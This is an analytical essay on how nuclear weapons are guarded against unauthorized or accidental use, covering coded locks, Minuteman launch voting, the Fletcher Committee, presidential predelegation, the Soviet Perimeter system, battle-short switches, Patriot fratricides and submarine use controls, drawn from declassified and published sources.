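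American designers require three conditions before a warhead can detonate: authorization from the President or a lawful successor, a clear signal of intent from the officer in command, and the right physical environment. A sensor checks the environment. In an artillery shell, for example, it must detect the acceleration of being fired from a gun. In the basic arrangement, one strong link depends on the officer's signal and another on the sensor. If each link would let stray current through in one accident in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both would do so in one accident in a million, the Department of Defense's limit for a credible accident.

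Making sure the two strong links would not fail for the same reason matters as much as making each one reliable. A hot enough fire could damage both at once, so designers also rely on the weak link to fail first.

| Part | What it guards against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock (PAL) | Crews, allies or thieves without authority | Anyone who has the code |
| Limit on tries | Guessing | A stolen code |
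| Buried barrier and disabling response | People with tools who try to go around the lock | A technician with the separate maintenance code |
| Strong link and unique signal | Stray current from lightning, static or damaged wiring | Someone who sends the right pattern on purpose |
| Environmental sensor | Detonation in storage or during handling | A real launch or drop, authorized or not |
| Weak link | Fires and crashes that could defeat the strong links | Accidents too mild to make it fail |

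Some weapons cannot have every safeguard. Troops carried atomic demolition munitions to the target by hand and set a timer, so a sensor had no distinctive flight or acceleration to detect. The Army instead stored them in containers that sensed tampering.

### The second launch vote

A Minuteman crew could not launch its missiles on its own. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two launch switches in a control centre were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both keys. Even when both officers turned them, the missiles would not launch until a second "vote" arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post.

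The first two officers could not supply the missing vote themselves, just as they could not have supplied a missing code. But headquarters can give a crew the code days before it is needed, and the crew can then use it whenever they like. A vote is harder to give in advance because the second crew has to decide at the time whether to cast it. The weak point is the wiring, as the airmen at Malmstrom showed when they made it possible to cast both votes from one room.

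In the 1961 design, buried cables linked five control centres to a squadron of 50 missiles. A crew that thought a launch command was wrong could send an inhibit command to suspend it. To keep one enemy agent from disarming the whole squadron this way, the designers let a second launch command override the inhibit command. If an attack left only one centre working, its crew could launch alone after waiting six hours.

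### What the Fletcher Committee recommended

In July 1961 the Secretary of the Air Force asked a group of outside experts and officials, chaired by the aerospace executive James Fletcher, to examine the Minuteman's safety and whether it could be fired more selectively. In its report, the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee* (1961), the group doubted the system's official safety figures. The specification for one piece of equipment allowed a failure probability of one in 10^25. The committee thought it much more likely that the engineers had missed the worst way for the system to fail.

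It found one such way in the voting. Suppose one crew voted to launch by mistake and a second crew inhibited the command. The mistaken vote stayed in force until somebody had visited every silo, so a third crew could launch all 50 missiles by itself. By then the crews would be on edge and expecting a real order. The committee wanted the system to clear a lone vote automatically after a short delay.

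The codes were also too exposed. A maintenance worker alone in a silo could get into the decoder, read the launch codes, and with enough time generate both votes himself. The committee recommended that the equipment erase its codes as soon as anyone opened it, and that two people handle the codes at every stage from the factory onwards.

The last check before launch was a mechanical wheel that moved forward one step for each correct bit of an 18-bit code and went back to the start at the first wrong one. If a fault fed random signals straight into the decoder at ten tries a second, it would hit the right code, one of 262,144 possible values, after about seven hours on average. The committee's engineers estimated 15 hours. The committee suggested that the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code, which would raise the average to about six months. It also wanted the crews to see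 the wheel's position at all times, so that they would notice if it had moved.

The biggest recommendation from Fletcher's committee was a separate launch-enable system. The committee first considered posting officers in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut the power to the rocket igniter and the silo door. The Air Force division in charge of the missile estimated that staffing these rooms would double the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for remote switches in the control centres, one for each of a centre's ten missiles. A missile would then need its own centre to enable it as well as two votes to launch it. The switches could be kept behind a combination lock, with access controlled by the wing commander or Strategic Air Command. The committee admitted that putting the enable switches in the same room as the launch officers was a compromise.

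The committee also wanted a simple wall between the two officers during a launch, so that neither could coerce the other, and it thought two people were too few for 50 missiles. It warned against multiplying the odds for each person as if people acted independently, like separate machines. It argued that people in similar surroundings may act alike, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts. A third officer in the same room would therefore add less protection than one somewhere else.

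The committee warned that the time between the activation of the first missile and the first 50 would be "extremely dangerous", because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect. Malmstrom entered that period thirteen months later, when it put its first ten missiles on alert.

### Four design principles

All of these devices keep the key apart from the weapon, though some do it better than others. Bellovin argues that a good lock does not contain the secret that opens it, so a thief can't find the secret by taking the lock apart. The Minuteman decoder broke this rule, which is why one maintenance worker was so dangerous. Designers must also protect the devices that store codes elsewhere. Anderson describes a control unit for airborne command posts that would blow itself up to protect its codes. In tests, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so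 the engineers rewrote the software to split each secret into two pieces and store them more than a millimetre apart. That way, no fragment could hold both.

A failure should leave the weapon safe. The weak link follows this rule, because a fire that burns the weapon also disables it. The Fletcher Committee deliberately broke the rule. Under its plan, a steady tone on the cable would hold each missile's enable switch in the safe position, and if the tone stopped, the switch would arm. The engineers feared that otherwise one explosion at a control centre could cut the cables and disable ten missiles. They could accept a switch that armed itself because the missile still needed two launch votes. But an enemy attack, or just a broken cable, would remove one of the safeguards when the crews were under the most pressure. A designer has to choose for each part whether a failure should block the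 weapon or unlock it, and armed forces that expect to lose their communications have a strong reason to let it unlock.

A barrier also works best when nobody can remove it and still have a working weapon. Someone with the right tools can take off a combination lock that covers a socket, but a lock buried among the firing parts is much harder to separate from them. The drawback is that a soldier in the field can't repair a weapon that has disabled itself by mistake.

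Finally, the safeguard should quickly reveal attempts to defeat it. A PAL that has shut down after too many wrong codes is hard to overlook. The Minuteman's cables could also detect suspicious signals, but the equipment would store the warning at the silo until the next maintenance visit. An enemy agent might have experimented with the cable for weeks before anyone knew. Under an engineering proposal in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division file, the warning would have gone to the control centres at once.

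### What is still secret

Nobody outside the programme can check most of this. After collecting declassified papers and filing requests for more, Bellovin wrote that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. He guessed that the lock might control the switches that let high voltage reach the detonators, or that the weapon might store part of its firing sequence in encrypted form and need the code to read it. He thought the evidence better supported the first guess.

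The open sources disagree even about basic points. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography to keep technicians from working out the master code. In this kind of cryptography, one key can be public without revealing the secret key paired with it. Bellovin found no hint of public-key cryptography in the PALs themselves and thought their codes were too short for it. Both could be right if the cryptography is in the equipment that manages the codes.

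Some of the secrecy must be useful, since knowing where the tamper sensors are would help a thief. But a lock that depends on a hidden design stops working when the design leaks, and the United States has not relied on secrecy alone. In 1971 it offered the technology to the Soviet Union, apparently judging that better control of Soviet weapons mattered more than keeping the technology secret. The Soviets declined, preferring to have people monitor other people.

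Outsiders also cannot verify the claim that a modern PAL would stop even a thief with a national laboratory's skills. Anderson reports that rival agencies try to break into the devices during testing, but he does not say how often they succeed.

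## The case for crisis modes planned in advance

At Malmstrom, Colonel Andrus had a few days to find a way around the two-centre rule, and the airmen who found it were also trying to get missiles ready. Nobody had decided beforehand whether two crews could share a room, for how long, or who would put the wiring back. A better lock might have stopped him, but SAC would then have had ten missiles it could not use, and so a strong reason to hand out the codes. Supporters of planned crisis modes argue that if people are going to loosen a safeguard anyway, they should decide while things are calm who may loosen what, when and for how long.

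A sound crisis mode has five parts. The *trigger* is the condition for switching the mode on, and someone other than the person who wants to use the mode should be able to check that it has been met. The *scope* is what the mode permits, and to whom. The *record* shows others that someone has switched the mode on. The *expiry* is when permission lapses automatically. The *return to normal* restores the safeguard, for example by changing the codes or rewiring a control centre. A general emergency exception, like the one in American nuclear surety rules, leaves the commander to decide much of this during the emergency.

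### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The United States planned its most serious crisis mode in the 1950s. In April 1956 President Eisenhower authorized his forces to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking US territory. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, explained in 1958 that it would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them (*Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). Drafting the instructions took about two years.

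The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the trigger in their orders to SAC, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. A commander could act only if events were moving too fast for the President or his stand-in to decide on the particular case. To retaliate for an attack on the United States, he also needed confirmation, through procedures the President had approved, that a nuclear attack had actually happened, and contact with the President had to be impossible. Each commander also had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

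Eisenhower told a meeting in June 1958 that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, including those of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, and that they would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else, according to Burr (2001). It was less settled how far down the authority could be delegated. The 1957 authorization allowed it to reach the commanders of individual field armies, fleets and air forces, but by December 1958 Eisenhower was worried about this. He did not want it passed to someone like the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington that got these papers declassified.

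The drafters also tried to rule out nuclear use in small incidents. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft that banned using nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required any use to be reported to the President immediately. The later instructions covered attacks on "major" forces made "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001).

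Definitions like these are hard to write. Lay found that the August 1958 draft counted a submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack, although elsewhere it defined an attack as a major assault. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet or Chinese bloc, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. A commander defending his forces could strike every element of the attacking force, including those on Soviet territory, and Lay warned that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation.

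Under the orders, the authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the President or whoever was acting for him. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also has the commander warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets, though he could not have recalled a ballistic missile.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, and Kenneth Geers, a cyber-security analyst, make the case for predelegation in their 2017 chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. It defeats an enemy's plan to disarm the country by killing its leaders, and it costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack. The use is legal because the commander acts on instructions from an elected president. The ordinary line of succession, by contrast,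 runs through officials who might be dead, out of reach or unprepared to run a nuclear war. If command passed automatically to the next surviving officer, several people could end up acting as president at once as communications links failed and came back.

But predelegation cannot work if someone higher up holds the code to the lock. A commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order, so, as Feaver and Geers point out, he can also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. The safeguard then depends on his integrity and on how he reads his instructions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. Eisenhower, who wanted commanders to wait for an attack, had Deputy Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates brief them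 in person so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

### What Johnson inherited

President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. In September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized it for him in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the President? | What he may hit |
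|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or from space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
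| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

This scope is well designed in some ways. It gave commanders the most freedom where a mistake would kill the fewest civilians, and the restriction in the last row closed the route to retaliation that had worried Lay.

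The third row was wrong, or at least incomplete. That March, General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, had explained that the instructions covered every country in the Soviet and Chinese camps except Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). Eisenhower's orders to SAC had referred to retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and Johnson thought the instructions he was approving were "basically the same". The wording may have become broader since Eisenhower, or the war plan may have been less selective than the orders. Either way, a president who relied on Bundy's page would not have learned that his commanders might attack China for something the Soviet Union had done.

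By 1964 the main war plan let the President hold back strikes on China or on particular Soviet allies, but a general acting for a dead president did not have the same choice until 1968.

The trigger also had a gap. A commander who could not reach the President had to know whom to try next, and notes from a White House meeting on 4 March 1964 put the Vice President next, followed by Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. But the country had no Vice President at the time, and the next in line by law was the Speaker of the House, as Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*.

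On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers proposed three changes to commanders' instructions, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). Commanders could respond against the Soviet Union or China alone, and on a limited scale, because the attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would come in two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. The commanders were briefed before the new version took effect.

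Nobody had planned for that review. Each use of the authority would have expired when contact with the President returned, but the authority itself had no end date, so it could stay in force for years after the war plan had changed. Secrecy also kept out most of the people who might have caught the problem. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct the record when Bundy suggested a statement. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the government planned to revoke some or all of the authority in 1976. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that parts of it still existed. The public record does not show whether any of it remains in force.

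One objection, made in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023), is that states endanger stability if they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders early in a crisis. Eisenhower's instructions partly avoid this problem, because tension alone did not activate them. But a commander cannot use his authority after contact is lost unless he already has the means to fire, and during the crisis only the wording of the instructions restrains him.

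### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders, and it built a crisis mode that they would have to switch on. The system is called Perimeter, but many in the West know it as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) described it as a doomsday machine that would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. He based part of his account on two Soviet long-range missile launches, 40 minutes apart, that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984.

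Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a more cautious account. He warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and that much of it comes from memoirs and interviews. As Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. In peacetime, the launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
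2. If early-warning systems report an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their portable terminals. This connects the channels that can carry a launch order, but it does not order a launch.
4. The leaders wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and can then order a launch or decide against one.
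5. If they are gone, a reserve command post can issue the order. It first has to confirm the explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post have been lost.

Perimeter is one way to deliver the launch order. Its command missiles transmit the order straight to individual silos, bypassing the levels of command in between. The two launches in 1984 would fit a test in which a command missile flew first and triggered the second launch, but they do not show whether a person or a machine started the sequence.

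Analysts dispute how much freedom the officers at the reserve post have, and nobody outside the system knows. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they might have switched on in a "threatening period", telling the adversary that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. Blair was therefore right that the Soviets had prepared to strike back without their leaders, but the evidence is against a fully automatic system.

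Two Russians with knowledge of the system, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their testimony from the magazine *Wired*. A leader who fears losing his missiles has a reason to fire on an uncertain warning. If he trusts that someone will retaliate after his death, he can send the preliminary command and wait. Insiders have an obvious motive to present the system favorably, and their claim about its purpose is hard to check. But it fits the procedure, which let leaders take a cautious step without committing themselves to war.

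The trigger is stronger than the American one in an important respect, because the Soviet reserve post got its authority only if the leaders granted it in time, whereas American commanders always had their conditional authority. But a surprise attack that killed the leaders before step three would leave the reserve post without permission. The end of the mode is harder to judge, because Podvig's account of the procedure includes no time limit and no steps for withdrawing the preliminary command. If the warning turned out to be false, somebody would have to withdraw that command from every post that had received it.

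### Battle short

Some crisis modes are simply a switch. Ships' radars, transmitters and generators have interlocks and cut-outs that shut them down if they overheat or if someone opens a cabinet with high voltage inside. A battle short overrides these so that the equipment keeps running in a fight. MIL-HDBK-454, the US military's general guidelines for electronic equipment, defines a battle short as a switch that bypasses the normal interlocks on mission-critical equipment, meaning equipment whose mission fails if it shuts down.

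If a radar shuts down to save a transformer while a missile is approaching, the navy may lose the ship. NASA used the same idea during the first Moon landing. Gene Kranz, the flight director, recalled that Mission Control went into "battle short" before the descent, holding its main circuit breakers closed, because his team would rather burn out equipment than lose power.

Designers can limit which safeguards a crisis mode overrides. On the US Army's Tactical Quiet generators, battle short overrides most of the automatic shutdowns, but those for overspeed and short circuits still work. An engine running far too fast may destroy itself within seconds, so overriding the overspeed shutdown would give the crew almost no extra power. Overriding the shutdown for high coolant temperature is more useful, because a hot engine may run long enough to finish the job.

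The main danger of bypassing an interlock is to people. An interlock that cuts the power when a technician opens a cabinet protects the technician, who may not know that the crew has bypassed it. A guarded switch and a warning light help only people who can see them.

Whoever is allowed to throw the switch judges when to use it, and a written record depends on the unit's log. The clearest gap in a simple switch is that it has no expiry, so it stays where the crew left it after the attack is over. A timer would solve this on a generator in peacetime, but one that ran out during an attack would shut the machine down just when the switch was meant to keep it running. An alarm that sounds until someone confirms the setting would be a better compromise.

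### Control states and the Patriot

Air-defence crews use graded permissions every day. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A higher commander sets the permission level and can change it with one message.

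The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, also offers a choice of two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches missiles unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode was built for a heavy missile attack, when there may be too many targets for the crew to handle in time.

The 2003 war in Iraq tested these arrangements badly. On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request but got no valid reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a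 minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

No control state would have prevented this, since crews may defend themselves even under weapons hold. The self-defence exception was in effect a crisis mode, triggered by the computer's classification. The board found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the rules on anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so it had to reach headquarters through another battery and lacked the fullest picture of the airspace. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited a little longer.

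On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The American investigation found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the battery's safeguard failed. After the Tornado was shot down, the unit kept its launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the computer was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers could.

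The officer thought he was taking one step towards firing, but that step removed the last barrier. A crew needs to know what its settings will do in combination, and an order to change one setting should include a check of the others.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, but found that it operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots made nine engagements against missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

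There was no return to normal when the expected threat failed to appear. Iraq's air force did not fly, and the missiles came in small numbers. After the first days of the war, commanders had reason to switch to a more cautious setting, but there was no fixed point at which they had to reconsider.

| | Predelegation | Perimeter | Battle short | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack that leaves no time or means to consult the President | Leaders' preliminary command, then explosions and loss of command | Judgement of the crew or commander | Computer classification, or expected missile attack |
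| Scope | Named commanders and classes of target | Reserve post may order a launch | Selected protective cut-outs | Self-defence, or automatic launch at classified threats |
| Record | Immediate report, in the 1957 draft | Not public | Warning light and unit log | Reviewed by inquiries after the losses |
| Expiry | When contact returns, but no end date for the authority | Not public | None in a simple switch | No fixed point |
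| Return to normal | President takes back control, if he can | Not public | Switch off and inspect | New order from above |

### When the exception becomes the routine

The main objection to planned crisis modes is that an approved exception is easier to use than an improvised one. Andrus had to risk his career and rewire a control centre, whereas someone with an official override only has to say that the trigger has occurred. Over time, the override may become the ordinary way to work.

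Hospitals offer better evidence on this than armies, because their staff often use emergency overrides and the computer logs each use. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied an electronic patient-record system in Norwegian hospitals in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff could normally open only the records their role required, but the hospitals let them open others if they gave a reason, to avoid delaying treatment.

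In one month, about 5,300 of some 12,300 users (43 per cent) used the exception to open the records of about 54 per cent of roughly 99,000 patients, leaving about 295,000 entries in the log. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the exception was used too often and too widely to count as exceptional. Many staff had chosen a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one, so an auditor could not tell a doctor with an urgent case from someone looking up a neighbour.

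Many of the 43 per cent of staff in these figures probably needed the records for ordinary work that the access rules had failed to anticipate, such as covering for a colleague in another department. The figures therefore do not show that all of them were snooping. They do show designers a risk: if the normal mode does not let people do their jobs, they will use the emergency mode instead, and genuine emergencies will be hard to pick out among the routine entries.

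Defenders of planned modes reply that logging, expiry and later review are meant to prevent this. The Norwegian hospitals kept logs, but these had far too many entries to review. At two minutes per entry, auditing one month's log would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for a month.

Reviewing access logs can work when it is quick and selective. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022), by Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, covers 444 employees at an American medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged for opening records without authority. About half received an email warning, and only 2 per cent of them did it again, compared with 40 per cent of those who got no email. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and Culbertson ran a company that sells such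 monitoring, so the size of the effect needs confirming. The study also dealt with ordinary misuse, not emergency overrides. Still, it suggests that people change their behaviour when they learn that someone reviews the log.

There is less evidence on expiry dates, and the military cases mostly show what happens without them. Johnson had approved the old instructions more than four years before his advisers called them dangerous. A fixed expiry date would have forced them to review the instructions sooner, though tired officials can easily renew a dangerous rule.

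Commanders would probably use a military crisis mode far less often than nurses open records, so a reviewer could examine every case. But the hospitals could tolerate late review because most wrongful uses did limited harm and the staff member would be back the next day to be warned. A review of a mistaken missile launch can only help to prevent the next one. The more harm a single use can do, the more a crisis mode has to rely on its trigger and scope.

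## What happens to a lock when its owner wants it open or the link is cut

A headquarters that can approve a crisis mode can usually also hand out the codes to a lock, so the lock stops crews, thieves and allied pilots but not the authority that holds the codes. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the codes for today's Minuteman missiles come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the American government's codes, and US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces.

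The three camps disagree on this point. Supporters of rules argue that if headquarters will open the lock in a bad crisis, the lock protects the weapons mainly when nobody is tempted to fire them. Supporters of locks answer that someone away from the front still has to decide to send the codes. Supporters of planned crisis modes expect headquarters to release the codes early, and want to settle beforehand who may send them and how to lock the weapons again.

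### How an owner empties a lock

The simplest way to make sure a lock can be opened is to send the codes out at the start of an alert, in case messages fail later. In the 1980s the Federation of American Scientists warned that advance preparations for nuclear use would make NATO more likely to lose control of its weapons and use them inadvertently. It also expected the Soviet Union to respond by raising the readiness of its own missiles, which would leave both sides with less warning time. But NATO could have moved its weapons forward while they were still locked, so the risk of losing control depended heavily on when the codes were sent.

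On long-range missiles, the lock inside the warhead (the PAL) is already open in peacetime. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, explain that staff unlock it before they fit the warhead to a missile in a silo or submarine. To launch, the crew still needs a separate unlock code for the launch system, which arrives with the President's order.

If the President orders a limited strike, the Pentagon can send a selective code that lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets. But the President might want to authorize more in case a missile fails, he loses contact after boarding a helicopter, or a new target appears during launch preparations, which take two to seven minutes in a silo field and 15 to 20 on a submarine. He could authorize back-up strikes in advance or release a universal unlock code, which would let every missile crew on land and at sea launch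 all its missiles.

After a universal release, the crews could fire again without hearing from the President. A submarine crew can pause its launch sequence and resume later without repeating the whole checklist. To lock the weapons again, the NSA has to issue new codes, and couriers have to carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. Blair and colleagues write that this often takes a full day at a missile base, while some submarines may need days or weeks just to get back to port. Two governments could therefore agree to a ceasefire after one small strike and still have submarines at sea with unlocked missiles.

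Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer and Sébastien Philippe a safety engineer on a strategic nuclear weapon, so they knew this kind of system from experience. Their claim about the universal code is still a prediction, since no president has ever ordered a limited nuclear strike. They conclude that the United States should rely less on limited strikes. An unlock code that expired after a few hours might address part of their concern, but one that expired too soon could block a genuine second order.

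An owner can also choose a code that everyone knows. Blair (2015) claims that until 1977 crews enabled their Minuteman missiles with the code 00000000. He cites a June 1973 manual that told crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile).

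Where the code was kept matters more than its digits, because if it was in the launch control centre, the crew did not need anyone outside to supply it. Blair quotes SAC's history for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the centres. In an earlier account, which *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes, Blair wrote that SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about safeguards interfering with wartime orders.

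SAC took the code out of the room to save money on crews. With fewer crews, each officer would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two sleep during a shift. To make up for having only one officer awake, SAC required crews from 1977 to dial in a code that came with the launch order.

### The American submarines

For decades the United States exempted its missile submarines from outside locks. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed a weapons safety programme, explains the reasoning in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The Navy argued that a lock would be redundant because a submarine launch is complicated and involves many people. Silo locks, by contrast, were meant to stop two people from starting a war on their own.

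The change came from a review of nuclear safeguards at the end of the Cold War. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction, chaired by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The committee was already doing its research in November 1991, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, though Lyman dates its creation to 1992. Its 1992 report recommended an outside control on the submarines' missiles. Cheney ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive.

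NTI, relying on secondary sources, dates the system's completion to 1996 or 1997. Lyman reports that the Navy installed it on every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and brought it fully into force on 1 October.

The Navy locked up the captain's key, without which the crew cannot launch. It works like this:

1. A team on shore sets the combination of a new safe on the submarine. The team works in two groups, and each knows only half the combination.
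2. The captain's key goes into the safe, and the submarine sails without the combination.
3. A genuine launch message carries a value from which the crew can work out the combination.
4. The crew opens the safe while it carries out the other launch preparations, so the extra step should not delay the launch.

The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so one jammed lock cannot block an order. Lyman calls this "use control" rather than a PAL because it locks one component of the launch system, not the individual weapons. The safe is probably a weaker barrier than a lock inside a warhead, since it spends weeks at sea with a crew that has tools.

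Lyman writes that, with the Cold War over, the committee was willing to accept slightly less readiness in return for a lower risk of nuclear war. He says the aim was not to prevent a rogue launch, and that the committee looked at the rogue-crew argument and found it "fallacious". The captain also gained a second check on whether an order was real. Before 1997 he compared one code in the message with a sealed code on board. Now the message also has to open the safe, and separate organizations create and deliver the two sets of values, so a forger would need both. Much of the committee's report is still classified, so outsiders cannot check what it concluded about rogue crews, and Lyman, a former submariner, may be inclined to think well of crews.

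### Why Britain chose otherwise

British submarines carry the same type of missile but have no such lock. The American system did not add one to them because the US Navy required its designers to leave the equipment it shared with Britain unchanged.

Rear Admiral John Gower, who managed policy on British nuclear command from 2008 to 2014, gives Britain's "last resort" policy as the main reason its system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic" (Gower 2019, *United Kingdom*). Britain is a small country, he argues, and one overwhelming strike might kill the Prime Minister and destroy the means of sending an order. The Prime Minister's letter to each submarine commander is meant for that case. If the combination to a safe were in London, a captain whose letter told him to retaliate could not carry out the order.

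Britain relies on procedures instead of the kind of lock the Americans use. In a crisis, the Prime Minister can name deputies to decide whether to fire if he or she is killed. Two officers other than the captain authenticate any firing message that reaches the submarine. The captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks on whether Britain has suffered such a strike. The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, although the Prime Minister can shorten this in a crisis.

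The Ministry of Defence has made a different argument. In 2007, after a BBC report on the missing locks, it said that safeguards of the PAL type "are not relevant" because a launch needs key individuals from a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The US Navy made the same argument for years before it accepted a lock. If a large crew makes unauthorized use unlikely, a lock adds little protection, but that alone is no reason to refuse one. Gower's argument is a reason to refuse a lock even if it would add some protection.

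Trust in officers seems to have mattered as well. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Defence Secretary that the government would need to be certain its weapons were under "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious to suggest" that senior officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances, according to Smith's account of the BBC's findings. Britain's air-dropped bombs had no code either. Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, reports that until 1998 a person could arm one with a bicycle-lock key. The last-resort policy does not explain why these bombs lacked a code, because they were not on a submarine that might be the last surviving part of the force.

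### When the link is cut

If a weapon's lock needs a code from distant leaders, the force may be unable to fire once those leaders are dead. Losing the link can also make an unauthorized launch harder to stop. In October 2010 a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming lost computer contact with its launch centres for 45 minutes. Blair pointed out in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews could no longer detect or cancel an unauthorized launch command. Missiles that received such a command would have waited about half an hour for a cancellation and then launched. Security teams are supposed to drive to each silo and insert a pin that stops the missile from arming, but they could not have reached all 50 in that time.

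Blair called this a remote worst case, and the Pentagon dismissed it as implausible. An intruder would still have needed valid unlock codes. Unlike a veto, which works only while the crew can reach the missile, a coded lock stays shut when the cable fails. That also makes the lock dangerous to a government that wants to retaliate.

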